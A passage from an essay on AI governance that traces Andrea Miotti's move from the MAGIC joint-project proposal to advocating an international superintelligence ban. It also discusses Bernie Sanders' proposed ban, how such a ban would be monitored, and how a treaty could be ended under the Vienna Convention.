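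Miotti's emphasis has changed. In 2023 he, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC. *A Narrow Path*, which he published in 2024, proposes a twenty-year halt, then stable international institutions, and only then laying the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control. By April 2026 ControlAI's stated mission was an international prohibition. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a \$50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour put the campaign's chance of success at about 10% with \$50 million a year and about 30% with \$500 million. These are guesses by people raising money for the campaign.

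In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June, Miotti (2026) called prohibition "the only solution" because no technical method in sight would let people control AI vastly more capable than themselves. The article neither mentions an exempt joint project nor withdraws the 2023 proposal. But it argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government, and this reasoning would apply equally to a consortium. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in *Time* on 23 September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

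He therefore now supports a ban on superintelligence, with no public role for MAGIC. The ban and MAGIC are compatible in principle, because a ban could allow a joint project that stops well short of superintelligence. It would be hard to know where to stop, though, because developers have not been able to predict what their next model can do.

Senator Bernie Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI. His bill would direct the US government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He describes superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that can operate "independently beyond our control". If a treaty used those words, a government could claim that its own system was under control and so permitted. The ban would have to cover what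 a system is able to do, whether or not its owner says it is under control.

A prohibition would need almost the same inspectors, chip registers and penalties as an exclusive mandate. Miotti urges haste because the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. That possibility is also a reason to doubt a ban that covers only large training runs. Unlike a ban, an authorized project would keep some legitimate work ahead of a cheat's.

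Drafters of a permanent ban also have to decide how it could end. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without a clause on ending or leaving it normally ends only if every party consents. Any one signatory could then keep the ban in place even after scientists had solved the safety problem. A party might try to end or leave the treaty by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks this would most likely happen if a non-member came close to building more advanced AI than the members have.
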